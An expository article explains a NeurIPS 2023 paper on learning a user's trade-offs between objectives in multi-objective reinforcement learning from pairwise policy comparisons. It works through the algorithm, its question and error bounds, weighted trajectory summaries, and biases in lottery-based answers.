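# Learning a User's Trade-offs from Comparisons: The Work of Avrim Blum and Coauthors

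## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants by asking questions, so that a program or an adviser can choose well for them. The task is hardest when the person has competing goals. An investor wants high returns and low risk, for example, and a driver wants a short trip, light traffic and perhaps a pleasant view. Most people can choose between two concrete options, but few can say how many minutes of delay a view is worth to them. The questions therefore have to be easy to answer and still reveal how the person trades one goal against another.

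*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* addresses this task for decisions made over many steps. Its authors are Han Shao, Lee Cohen, Avrim Blum, Yishay Mansour, Aadirupa Saha and Matthew R. Walter. Mansour worked at Tel Aviv University and Google Research, and the other five worked at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. Google Research lists it under an earlier title, *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback*, and omits Mansour from the author list.

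The paper contains algorithms and theorems but no experiments. Blum and his coauthors present it as a contribution to personalized machine learning and take no position on AI risk. They mention ChatGPT only as an illustration, for instance as a familiar product that asks people which of two answers they prefer.

### Why one reward cannot serve everybody

In standard reinforcement learning, a program looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward, and the reward is a single number that has to include everything the designer cares about. Shao and colleagues use Google Maps to illustrate the problem: people who ask for a route care about the average and worst arrival times, the traffic, the road surface and the scenery, but they weigh these factors differently.

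Suppose a motorway scores 8 points for time, 3 for light traffic and 1 for scenery, while a coast road scores 4, 5 and 7. A commuter who gives the three objectives weights of 3, 1 and 1 values the motorway at 28 and the coast road at 24. A tourist with weights of 1, 1 and 2 values the motorway at 13 and the coast road at 23. Whichever road a single reward function ranks first, the ranking will be wrong for one of them.

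Designers usually handle several objectives by tuning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, watches how the program behaves, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Because the engineer tries only a few weightings, the result may be far from the best available. The engineer also ends up making a trade-off that somebody else should make. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first got acceptable results from a single reward that combined the two aims. The later study tried several ways of weighing them and found better controllers. Tuning is also impractical for a navigation service, because somebody would have to repeat it for every driver.

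### The model

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has states (the junctions a driver can reach), actions (the turns available there), the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. Every run starts in the same state and lasts H steps. Each action earns k rewards, one for each objective, all between 0 and 1.

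A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A trajectory is one complete run through the process, such as one drive to the airport, and its return is the total reward for each objective. One policy can produce many trajectories, because traffic varies and the policy may be random. The average of their returns is the policy's value vector V(π), a list of k numbers between 0 and H.

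The user enters the model as a preference vector w*, a list of k non-negative weights that the algorithm cannot see. The personalized value of a policy is the weighted sum

⟨w*, V(π)⟩ = w*₁V₁(π) + w*₂V₂(π) + … + w*ₖVₖ(π).

The maximum of this sum over all policies is v*. A policy's suboptimality is v* minus its personalized value. Shao and colleagues want to find a policy with small suboptimality using as few questions as possible.

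If w* were known, an algorithm could use it to combine each list of rewards into a single reward and solve the resulting ordinary MDP by standard methods, without asking the user any questions. The only difficulty is therefore learning the proportions among the weights. Their overall size doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The algorithm learns the user's trade-offs through comparison queries, each of which shows the user two policies. If their personalized values differ by more than a small number ε, the user names the better policy. Otherwise the user answers "indistinguishable". The precision ε is the largest difference the user cannot notice, and the algorithm is not given ε in advance.

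If ε is 5, the commuter above cannot tell the motorway from the coast road, because for that commuter they differ by only 4. The size of the weights does matter here. Someone with weights of 6, 2 and 2 has the same tastes but sees a gap of 8, and so gives a definite answer. Shao and colleagues leave the size of w* free so that some users can be more discerning than others.

"Indistinguishable" here means that two options have nearly equal weighted sums, not that a person finds them too different to compare. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study a setting with "incomparable" as a separate fourth answer, for cases where each option is better on some objective. A user in the 2023 model never needs that answer, because the weights always resolve the conflict between objectives.

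The guarantees rest on five assumptions:

- The algorithm knows the MDP, including the chances of moving between states. Where nobody knows these, Shao and colleagues suggest estimating them first and accepting the extra error.
- It also knows the objectives. Somebody has already decided which k quantities count and how each action scores on them.
- The user's preferences are linear, with non-negative weights. An extra unit of scenery is worth the same to a user who already has plenty of it as to one who has none.
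- Answers contain no noise. Any gap above ε produces the correct answer every time.
- There is a do-nothing policy, worth zero on every objective.

Assuming linear utilities makes the problem much easier. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, show how hard it can be without some such structure. Suppose we know only that two people never object to having more of any objective. Any procedure for finding the outcome that maximizes the sum of their utilities then needs, in the worst case, an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The paper also settles on linear weights.

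Linearity also makes the user neutral to risk. Hayes and colleagues distinguish people who judge a policy by its average result from people who judge each outcome separately, such as a patient who undergoes a treatment once. This distinction doesn't matter for a linear user, who values a coin flip between a wonderful drive and a dreadful one exactly as much as a certain drive halfway between them.

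The do-nothing policy means staying put in navigation, refusing to play in chess, and giving no answer for a chatbot. Mathematically, it only ensures that the zero vector is among the value vectors. The algorithm needs this because mixing another policy with the do-nothing policy scales down that policy's value vector. Together with non-negative rewards and weights, the do-nothing policy also implies that no user strictly prefers staying at home to any route. The model therefore has to express drawbacks such as travel time as positive quantities, for example as minutes saved relative to a slow baseline.

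### Why the user compares whole policies

Shao and colleagues doubt that people can state their weights directly, such as a 3 for scenery, a 2 for traffic and a 1 for road surface, especially when making a sequence of decisions. If they could, the problem would be easy. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that setting weights is difficult because it means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Decision analysts therefore usually show people the alternatives before asking about their preferences.

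Scores for individual options are not much better. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, cite earlier research reporting that people find numerical ratings unnatural and that their ratings shift with their mood, while comparisons stay more consistent over time.

Their experiments tested different ways of asking people to compare options. Fifty people recruited online chose among job offers while playing a described character, with one minute for each format. They answered about 15 pairwise questions in that time, but only 8 to 10 that asked them to rank or group offers, and they reached jobs of similar quality in all formats. More people preferred ranking than any other format, and ranking did better than pairwise questions in simulations. So there is a fair case for asking people to compare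 options rather than score them, but the case for showing exactly two is weaker and rests mainly on how simple such questions are to answer and analyse.

The remaining question is what the user should compare. Comparing single steps doesn't work, because a left turn at one junction has no value apart from the rest of the route. Comparing complete drives can also fail. Shao and colleagues give a counterexample in which one policy produces a good or bad trajectory at random and another always produces a mediocre one.

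Suppose the mediocre drive is worth 4 to the user, the good drive 10 and the bad drive 0, and the random policy gives a good or bad drive with equal probability. The random policy then averages 5, which is better than the mediocre drive. If the good drive is worth only 6, the random policy averages 3, which is worse. The user ranks the three drives in the same order in both cases, so more questions about single drives would not show which policy is better. The user has to compare whole policies, including the probabilities of their outcomes. Because a policy written out as a table of states and actions is nearly unreadable, the authors also devise a way to summarize it as a few weighted trajectories.

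Zilberstein and colleagues make a similar choice for the allocation of donor hearts. Earlier studies asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues think such questions confuse means with ends, so they ask people to compare the overall results of an allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list and outcomes after transplant. Participants answered an average of about 40 questions each. The profiles they compared are hypothetical and need not match any feasible policy, whereas the decision maker in the 2023 model could actually carry out every option.

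### Two neighbouring problems

Most earlier work on several objectives aimed instead to find a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every possible user. The Pareto set, or Pareto front, is one such set. It contains every policy that no other policy dominates, where one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For users with linear preferences, a smaller set is enough. Hayes and colleagues call it a convex coverage set, and it contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. With finitely many states and actions, a finite convex coverage set always exists, even though the Pareto front is often infinite when policies can randomize.

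Computing such a set makes sense when the weights will be known later. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance commuters' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute the set once and look up the right policy each morning. More recently, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) analyses how much simulated experience a program needs so that a single dataset works for every preference vector.

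Scenery has no published price, though, and a person can't tell from the set alone which policy to take. Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam on controlling traffic in a busy area, with 11 objectives. They simulated 256 settings, and 75 were left after they removed the dominated ones. Two experts from the city then answered 20 and 22 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, and they ended up with different settings. Shao and colleagues do without the full set and look for one policy for one user.

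The closest predecessor, *IMO3* (2022) by Wang, Wang and colleagues, has the same aim, but the user answers a different question. A system designer sees the estimated values of one policy on all objectives and rates it "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The designer's utility is again a weighted sum with hidden weights. The answer is random. A policy with utility u is rated "acceptable" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so a utility of 0 gives even odds and a utility of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The decisions are simpler than in the 2023 model, with one action in each situation, but the program has to estimate the policies' values from logged data, whereas the 2023 model takes those values as known.

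Shao and colleagues call this a strong query model and regard comparisons as more natural. They believe theirs are the first algorithms with theoretical guarantees for finding one user's policy by comparing policies. The query model is strong because the noise in its yes-or-no answers carries information. If a designer accepts a policy 88 times out of 100, that frequency shows how much the policy is worth relative to the designer's baseline. A noiseless comparison needs no baseline, but it shows only which policy the user prefers, or that the two are close, and repeating it adds nothing.

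## How do comparisons reveal a user's trade-off, and how many are needed?

A single comparison narrows down the user's weights but doesn't determine them exactly. Suppose there are two objectives, and policy A has the value vector (8, 2) while policy B has (3, 6). If a user prefers B to A, then 3w₁ + 6w₂ is larger than 8w₁ + 2w₂, so the second weight is more than 1.25 times the first, but it could be 1.3 times or 30 times as large.

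If one option in every pair is better on all objectives, every user gives the same answers, and no number of comparisons will reveal anyone's weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) describe this extreme case in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. A program for learning the weights therefore has to design its questions. The algorithm of Shao and colleagues picks a few policies, finds out what each is worth to the user relative to a benchmark, and then solves for the weights.

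### Step 1: choosing the policies

The benchmark should be a policy that the user values highly. For each of the k objectives, the algorithm computes the policy that does best on that objective alone, which is an ordinary single-reward problem. The user then picks a favorite from these k policies through k − 1 successive comparisons, and that policy becomes the benchmark.

The value of the user's ideal policy, v*, is a sum of k parts, one for each objective, so at least one part is v*/k or more. The winner on that objective earns at least as much on it as the ideal policy does, so that winner is worth at least v*/k. The user may overlook a difference of up to ε while choosing, but the benchmark is still worth at least v*/(2k) if ε is no larger than v*/(2k). A more valuable benchmark makes the measurements more accurate, because ε is a smaller fraction of its value.

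In the example, let the hidden weights be (1, 2) and let ε be 0.5. A is better on the first objective and B on the second. A is worth 12 to the user and B is worth 15, so the user picks B.

The k winners may contain too little information to use for the rest of the procedure. Shao and colleagues give an example with a single decision and three objectives, where the winners have the values (8, 4, 2), (85/12, 25/6, 35/12) and (1, 2, 3). The middle winner is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the last, so a user's value for it follows from their values for the other two. Two users with weights of (1, 12, 1) and (5, 1, 7) both value the winners at 58, 60 and 28, respectively, so no question about the winners could distinguish these users. But they should make different choices when offered another option with the values (7.5, 4.1, 2.9), which is not the best on any objective. The first user values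 it at 59.6 and should reject it, while the second values it at 61.9 and should take it.

The algorithm therefore builds its own set of basis policies, starting from the benchmark. At each stage, it takes a set of directions at right angles to all the value vectors it already has and adds the policy whose value vector extends farthest along any of them, forwards or backwards. It stops when no policy's value vector extends along any of these directions. The number of basis policies, d, is at most k. In the example, the direction at right angles to B's (3, 6) is (2, −1). A scores 14 along it and C scores 7, so the algorithm adds A.

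Finding the other basis policies requires computation but no questions to the user. These policies depend on the user only through the benchmark, which is one of k candidates, so a service with a million users would compute at most k sets and reuse them.

### Step 2: measuring them against the benchmark

The user has already said that B is better than A, but not by how much. To find out, the algorithm scales B down by mixing it with the do-nothing policy. Following B with probability α and otherwise doing nothing is worth exactly α times as much as B. If the user can't distinguish this mixture from A, then α is approximately A's value as a fraction of B's. For ratios above 1, the algorithm scales down A instead. The user has to judge a lottery each time, and the method assumes that people judge lotteries by their average value.

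The algorithm looks for the right α by binary search between 0 and 4k, starting in the middle. With two objectives, it tries 4 first.

| Trial ratio | Options the user compares | Worth to the user | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, or A with probability 0.25 | 15 and 3 | B |
| 2 | B, or A with probability 0.5 | 15 and 6 | B |
| 1 | A, or B | 12 and 15 | B |
| 0.5 | A, or B with probability 0.5 | 12 and 7.5 | A |
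| 0.75 | A, or B with probability 0.75 | 12 and 11.25 | A |
| 0.875 | A, or B with probability 0.875 | 12 and 13.125 | the mixture |
| 0.8125 | A, or B with probability 0.8125 | 12 and 12.1875 | indistinguishable |

The true ratio is 12/15, or 0.8, and the search stops at 0.8125. The first three questions were unnecessary here because the user had already preferred B to A. The general procedure starts high because a basis policy that isn't the best on any single objective may be worth up to 2k times as much as the benchmark.

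The same method works outside sequential decisions. Shao and colleagues suggest using it to find a person's ideal coffee beans, described by body, aroma, crema and roast, with water replacing the do-nothing policy. This requires that diluting a coffee by half halves its value to the drinker, a stronger assumption than the one about lotteries.

The search also depends on every answer being right. If the user mistakenly preferred the 0.5 chance of B to A, the algorithm would then look only at ratios below 0.5. The user would keep preferring A, and the search would never end. Zilberstein and colleagues ran simulations of several elicitation methods with six objectives and added random errors to the answers. A method by Ge and colleagues that runs a binary search on each weight was among the fastest with perfect answers, but its accuracy fell the most as the errors grew.

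### Step 3: solving for the weights

Each measured ratio gives a linear equation. The algorithm sets the benchmark's value to 1, which merely fixes the overall size of the weights. In the example this gives

3w₁ + 6w₂ = 1 (for B)

8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8125 (for A)

and the solution is approximately (0.068, 0.132). The second weight is 1.93 times the first, while the true ratio is 2. If there are fewer basis policies than objectives, many weight vectors fit the equations, but they all rank the policies in the same way, because every value vector is a combination of those in the basis.

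The algorithm now has an ordinary problem with a single reward and computes the best policy for it. Under the estimated weights, A is worth 0.81, B is worth 1 and C is worth 1.07. After eight comparisons, the algorithm recommends C, a policy the user never saw. This is the right choice, since C is worth 16 to the user.

The algorithm did not need very accurate weights to recommend C, which is the best policy for anyone whose second weight is between two-thirds of the first and three times the first. A much less discerning user with the same weights and an ε of 3 would call A and B indistinguishable. The search would then stop at its third trial and measure A and B as equally valuable. The algorithm would calculate the second weight as 1.25 times the first instead of twice the first, but it would still recommend C.

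### How the number of questions grows

With only three policies, the user could have compared them all in two questions. The algorithm is worthwhile when there are many policies. A map with 20 junctions and two possible turns at each has over a million policies, even without randomization, which is too many for a user to compare.

Shao and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons, meaning at most a constant multiple of k log(k/ε). The factor k comes from the k − 1 questions about the benchmark and the d − 1 ratios to measure. The logarithm comes from the binary search, which halves its range with every answer. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula.

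With six objectives and a user who notices differences of more than 5 per cent of the benchmark's value, choosing the benchmark takes five questions. Each of the five searches then starts with a range of 24 and has to hit a window at least 0.1 wide, which takes at most eight questions, so the total is at most 45. Zilberstein and colleagues needed a similar number in practice with a different algorithm. Their 26 participants, who also had six objectives to weigh, answered between 17 and 74 questions. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that, even with perfect answers, any method for learning k weights to within an accuracy η needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as k log(1/η). A method that learns the weights is therefore unlikely to need far fewer questions.

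An earlier paper, *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017), seems to conflict with this. It studies a program that has to divide n given items, such as restaurants, into those a person likes and those the person dislikes. The program may ask whether the person likes an item, or which of two items the person likes more. About log n questions are enough if two numbers describe each item, but with three numbers, some collections of items require a number of questions proportional to n. Shao and colleagues take this to imply that learning a user's preferences over a finite set of points can require a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the set, even when the preferences are linear. For the map with 20 junctions, that would mean roughly a million comparisons.

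The bound doesn't apply to the problem Shao and colleagues study, mainly because their algorithm can ask about options outside the original list. The program of Kane and colleagues can only compare the items it has, while "B with probability 0.8125, otherwise do nothing" is a new option, built to answer a particular question. Value vectors from the same MDP also have more structure than arbitrary points. Shao and colleagues' task is easier too, since they want one policy that is nearly the best, while Kane and colleagues want the correct label for every item.

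More recent work shows that a program can often do well even when it can only ask about options on the list. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) find the best of N options by repeatedly using comparisons to sort a random sample, then discarding every option that the resulting order proves worse than the best in the sample. Each round removes at least half of the remaining options on average. The number of comparisons grows with log N and with a measure of how rarely the answers to earlier comparisons determine the answers to later ones. For choosing among subsets of n elements with hidden weights, roughly n² comparisons are enough, although there may be 2ⁿ subsets. With this approach, the user would not have to compare lotteries. However, it assumes that the user notices every difference, however small, and the 2023 model does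 not assume this.

### How close the result is to the best policy

The guarantee on quality is much weaker than the guarantee on the number of questions. In their Theorem 1, Shao and colleagues bound the suboptimality of the chosen policy by

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · ε^(1/3)).

The proof in their appendix gives a slightly larger exponent, d + 16/3, and shows that the O hides factors that depend on the number of steps H and the size of the user's weights. In the example, the formula gives about 280 before any hidden factors are included, although no policy there can fall short by more than 16. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error shrinks as ε gets smaller, but it is little help in estimating how large the error is.

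The precision ε is a property of the user, so asking more questions can't improve it. This makes the cube root matter, because a user who notices differences a thousand times finer gets a bound only ten times better. By contrast, Ge and colleagues assume perfect answers and let the program choose how accurate the weights should be. If a program could choose ε in this way, the cube root would hardly matter, because making ε a thousand times finer would take only about ten more questions per ratio.

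The cube root comes from how the proof handles nearly parallel basis policies. Suppose the basis policies have values (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny, and the benchmark (1, 0, 0) is worth 1 to the user. The only evidence about the third weight is the small difference between the first and last policies. If the measured ratio is off by ε, the estimate of the third weight is off by ε/η, which is 10 when ε is 0.01 and η is 0.001.

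Even an error this large does little harm in this case. The algorithm always adds the policy that reaches farthest in a new direction, so if the last policy gets only 0.001 of the third objective, no other policy gets more. An error of 10 in that weight therefore changes the value of any policy by at most 0.01. The usual method of proof does not account for this, because it bounds the error in the weights and then multiplies by the length of the longest value vector.

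Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by truncating the system of equations. They choose a threshold δ, keep only the basis policies that extend farther than δ in their new direction, and take the shortest weight vector that fits the remaining equations, which puts no weight on the discarded directions. Ignoring those directions adds an error proportional to δ, because no policy extends far along them. Errors in the measured ratios add an error proportional to ε/δ², because a small error tilts a short vector more than a long one, and nearly parallel equations then amplify the tilt. Raising δ increases the first error and reduces the second. The two balance when δ is proportional to ε^(1/3), and the total error is then also proportional to ε^(1/3).

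Their Theorem 2 applies to an algorithm that truncates the system, and it bounds the suboptimality by O(k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3)). This bound is much smaller than Theorem 1's when there are many objectives. With ten objectives and ten basis policies, the factor in front of ε^(1/3) is about 1.2 billion in Theorem 1 and about 150 in Theorem 2. The algorithm in Theorem 1 keeps all the equations, and the error bound in its proof grows by a factor of √k + 1 with each basis policy beyond the threshold. Shao and colleagues accept this because they think of k as a small constant.

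Truncation requires someone to set δ in advance, but a good value depends on ε, which is unknown. Shao and colleagues suggest estimating ε by asking the user to compare the benchmark with a slightly scaled-down version of itself. The user in the example would notice the 0.6 difference between B and a 96 per cent chance of B, but not the 0.45 difference between B and a 97 per cent chance of B, so ε is between 3 and 4 per cent of B's value.

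### Is the cube root necessary?

Shao and colleagues give a small example that suggests the answer may be no. The basis policies have the values (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, η, −η), and the user's first weight is 1. If the search overestimates both ratios by ε, the other two weights are off by (ε/2)(1 + 1/η) and (ε/2)(1 − 1/η). With an ε of 0.001 and an η of 0.01, these errors are about 0.05 and −0.05, fifty times as large as ε. But the algorithm chose the last policy because no other reaches farther in the direction (0, 1, −1), so every policy scores almost the same on the second and third objectives, and the two errors nearly cancel. No policy's value is off by more than (1 + √2)ε, or about 0.0024. Shao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds in general.

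A simple argument shows that the suboptimality is at most proportional to ε. In the worked example, C's value vector is half of A's plus two-thirds of B's, so the error in C's estimated value is half of A's error plus two-thirds of B's. The search overestimated A by 0.1875 and made no error for B, so it overestimates C by half of 0.1875, however accurate the weights are. Any policy's error is likewise the sum of the basis policies' errors, each multiplied by a coefficient. When ε is at most v*/(2k), each basis policy's error is at most 2kε. Because each basis policy reaches the farthest of the directions tried, the absolute values of the coefficients for the policies other than the benchmark sum to less than (√k + 1)^(d−1). The suboptimality is therefore at most 4k(√k + 1)^(d−1) · ε.

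A better basis would also remove the exponential factor. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) describes a "barycentric spanner", a basis that can express every point of a given set with coefficients no larger than a fixed constant, such as 2. An algorithm can find one by repeatedly maximizing linear functions over the set. For policies, this means solving single-reward MDPs, as the 2023 algorithm already does. Measuring each policy in such a basis against the benchmark would limit the suboptimality to 8k²ε. Shao and colleagues do not make this argument, and no later paper seems to have published a better rate than theirs.

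## How can a policy be shown to a person?

A comparison query is useful only if the user can tell what the two policies would do. A policy written out in full is a long list of instructions such as "at junction 14, turn left". Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could judge a car's safety from such a list. The list leaves out the traffic, the accidents and the length of each road. To work out how long the trip takes, a driver would have to combine the list with the chances of moving between states and trace every possible journey.

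The shortest alternative is to show the value vector itself, which is all that matters to a user with linear preferences. The participants in the heart transplant study compared overall results in roughly this form. Shao and colleagues prefer to show a few complete journeys, each with a probability. In their example, a traveller can reach the airport by road in 40 minutes with probability 0.9, but an accident makes the trip take 3 hours with probability 0.1. The subway always takes 1 hour. The road's average is

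0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 minutes,

so a user who cares only about average travel time should take the road, provided that a difference of 6 minutes is large enough to notice.

### Weighted trajectory sets

Shao and colleagues call this kind of summary a weighted trajectory set. It contains at most k + 1 trajectories, where k is the number of objectives, and their probabilities add up to 1. The policy must be able to produce every trajectory in the set, which rules out a trip that jumps from Manhattan to New Orleans. The set's average return must also equal the policy's value vector exactly.

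Because the match is exact, a user with linear preferences gives the same answer about two sets as about the two policies behind them. The guarantees on quality and on the number of questions therefore still hold, and the only drawback is extra computing time. The sets can also be useful without the rest of the algorithm. For example, someone choosing among three robotic vacuum cleaners could look at three sets and pick one.

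Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such small sets exist. If a point in k-dimensional space is a weighted average of any number of points, it is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With one objective, two trajectories are always enough, one at or above the average and one at or below it.

The algorithm finds the set by removing trajectories one at a time. Suppose a policy has three possible trajectories, with returns of 0, 4 and 10 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average return is 5. The algorithm looks for a way to move probability between trajectories without changing the total probability or the average return. It can take three equal parts of probability from the return of 0 and two from the return of 10, and give all five to the return of 4, because 3 × 0 + 2 × 10 = 5 × 4. It increases the size of the parts until one of the probabilities reaches zero, which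 happens here when each part is 1/15. The probability of the return of 0 falls from 0.2 to zero, so that trajectory is removed. The probability of the return of 10 falls from 0.3 to 1/6, and that of the return of 4 rises from 0.5 to 5/6. The average return is still 5.

With more objectives, the algorithm picks any k + 2 trajectories and solves k + 1 linear equations, one for each objective and one for the total probability. Every round eliminates at least one trajectory, and the algorithm stops when k + 1 are left.

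### Finding the set without listing every journey

Compression takes time proportional to the number of trajectories it starts with. With 20 states and 10 steps, there may be 20¹⁰ trajectories, or about 10 trillion. Shao and colleagues avoid listing them all by building the trajectories one step at a time and compressing after each step.

The algorithm first works backwards from the end of the process and computes the average return still to come from every state, for every number of remaining steps. This lets it score an unfinished trajectory by adding the return so far to the average return of the rest. It then proceeds as follows:

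1. List every state that the policy can reach in one step, with its probability. The average score of these one-step trajectories is the value of the policy.
2. Compress the list to at most k + 1 trajectories.
3. Extend each survivor by every possible next state, and multiply its weight by the probability of that move. The average score stays the same, because the score of an unfinished trajectory is already the average over its extensions.
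4. Compress again, and repeat until the trajectories have H steps. Nothing remains to estimate at that point, so every score is an actual return.

For example, suppose the numbers above are the scores after the first step of a two-step trip. The first compression keeps the trajectories that score 4 and 10, with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. The one that scores 4 can end with a return of 2 (probability 2/3) or 8 (probability 1/3), while the other always ends with 10. Extending them gives three trajectories, with returns of 2, 8 and 10 and weights of 5/9, 5/18 and 1/6. The second compression removes the 10 and leaves 2 and 8 with a weight of 1/2 each. The weighted average is 5 at every stage.

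Theorem 3 gives the running time as O(k⁴H|S| + kH|S|²), where |S| is the number of states. The first term comes from compressing a list of at most (k + 1)|S| trajectories H times, and the second from the backward calculation. For 20 states, 10 steps and three objectives, the formula gives about 28,000 units of work, and the list holds at most 80 trajectories.

Shao and colleagues also describe a method that uses a graph with one layer for each time step. The flow along each edge is the probability that the policy makes that move at that time. The algorithm picks any path from start to finish that still carries flow, records it with a weight equal to the flow on its narrowest edge, and subtracts that amount along the whole path. This empties at least one edge, so the process ends after at most about H|S|² paths. By Theorem 4, the recorded paths reproduce the policy's value exactly, and finding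 them takes O(H²|S|²) time. Compressing them to k + 1 paths adds O(k³H|S|²). In the example with 20 states, the total is about 148,000 units, roughly five times as many as for the first method.

### Why not show a random sample?

Running the policy many times and showing the results would be simpler, but it would produce far too many trajectories for a person to read. With a sample of about log k/(ε′)² equally weighted trajectories, the average of every objective is very probably correct to within ε′. Even for an error of 0.1, that means around a hundred trajectories.

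Shao and colleagues' main objection is that a sample can miss rare events. Suppose one car crashes on 1 trip in 1,000 and another on 1 trip in 10,000. Over 100 trips, the first car would have no crash about 90 per cent of the time, and the second about 99 per cent. A user who cares only about safety would usually see no difference between the cars, although the first is ten times as likely to crash.

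This mistake can't happen with a weighted trajectory set if safety is one of the objectives. If each trip scores 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for a crash, the first car averages 0.999, and a set can match that average only by including crashes with a total weight of 0.001.

However, the condition preserves only the average of each objective, not the spread of results. In the two-step example, the policy has a 20 per cent chance of a return of 0 (if that score is certain) and a 30 per cent chance of a return of 10, but the user sees only an even chance of 2 or 8. The choice of what to drop is also partly arbitrary. Moving probability in the opposite direction in the first compression would have removed the 4 and left an even chance of 0 or 10. A cautious person might accept the policy when shown 2 or 8 but refuse it when shown 0 or 10.

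### Do people judge by averages?

Shao and colleagues suggest that people could compare such sets in practice, but they did not test this. The sets also grow quickly with the number of objectives. For six objectives, each set may contain seven trajectories, each with six scores and a probability, so comparing two sets could involve 98 numbers, while two value vectors contain 12. Pictures of the routes might be easier to understand than the numbers, but this would also need testing.

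A more basic difficulty with the airport example is that many travellers would take the subway because they dread a possible 3-hour drive, even though the road is faster on average. Suppose a traveller cares only about arriving within 90 minutes to catch a flight. The road is fast enough 90 per cent of the time and the subway always is, so this traveller should take the subway. Applying the 90-minute limit to the averages would wrongly treat the two routes as equally good, because 54 and 60 minutes are both well within it.

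How often a person uses the policy also matters. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average is a sensible guide. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Roijers and colleagues advise judging a policy by its average when the same person uses it many times and the returns accumulate, and by single runs when the person uses it only a few times. In one of their examples, every run of a policy is worth nothing to the user, even though the policy averages 50 per cent more than another on both objectives.

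*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day can harm a worker, and so can the total over a month or the average over several years. Because harm is not proportional to dose, the best schedule on one timescale may not be the best on another. The linear preferences of the 2023 model can't represent such conflicts.

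A weighted trajectory set may even make the problem worse. It shows the user individual journeys, which encourages them to judge each one, but only the set's average is reliable.

### The lottery against doing nothing

The user also has to consider lotteries to answer the binary search's questions. For example, a 0.8 chance of taking the road to the airport means a 72 per cent chance of a 40-minute drive, an 8 per cent chance of a 3-hour drive and a 20 per cent chance of not going at all.

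Decision analysts have long used a similar question, the standard gamble, to measure how people value states of health. A person chooses between living in an impaired state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p but otherwise kills. The analyst varies p until the person has no preference between the two. If the person judges lotteries by their average utility, and full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the impaired state is worth p. In the 2023 algorithm, the benchmark policy takes the place of full health and the do-nothing policy takes the place of death.

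People can answer such questions, though not easily. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) put them to 302 adults in the UK in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*. About 65 per cent said they fully understood the task and 3 per cent said they did not understand it, but 56 per cent found it difficult or a little difficult.

Their answers are probably biased too. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, gives two reasons why the standard gamble generally makes impaired health look better than people really consider it:

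- People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with the change at about 0.35. Most answers to standard gambles lie well above that point, so a 70 per cent chance of full health may feel like 55 per cent, and people demand a higher chance before they accept the gamble.
- People also take the certain option as their starting point and see the bad outcome as a loss. Since losses weigh more heavily than gains, they again demand better odds.

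Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured both effects in 97 students in Rotterdam, using a series of choices that closed in on the point of indifference much as the 2023 binary search does. The median student gave losses twice the weight of gains. The corrections lowered the average value of the mildest of three health states from 0.75 to 0.506. The students also valued the states without lotteries, by saying how many years of full health they would accept in exchange for 20 years of impaired health. The values from the two methods differed before the corrections but not significantly afterwards, which supports Bleichrodt's explanation. The size of the bias is less certain, because 29 of the students gave some health state a lower value than one that was plainly worse.

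In the 2023 algorithm, this bias would make policies look more alike than they are. The algorithm adds the lottery to the better policy, and users would overvalue the one without it. A policy worse than the benchmark would therefore look too good, and a better one too bad, so the measured ratio would move towards 1.

The user in the worked example values policy A at 0.8 times benchmark B. If this user gives losses twice the weight of gains but judges probabilities correctly, the point of indifference moves from 0.8 to about 0.89. The algorithm would then estimate the second weight as 1.6 times the first instead of twice. It would still recommend C, but it could recommend the wrong policy when the options are closer in value, and more questions of the same kind would not correct the error.

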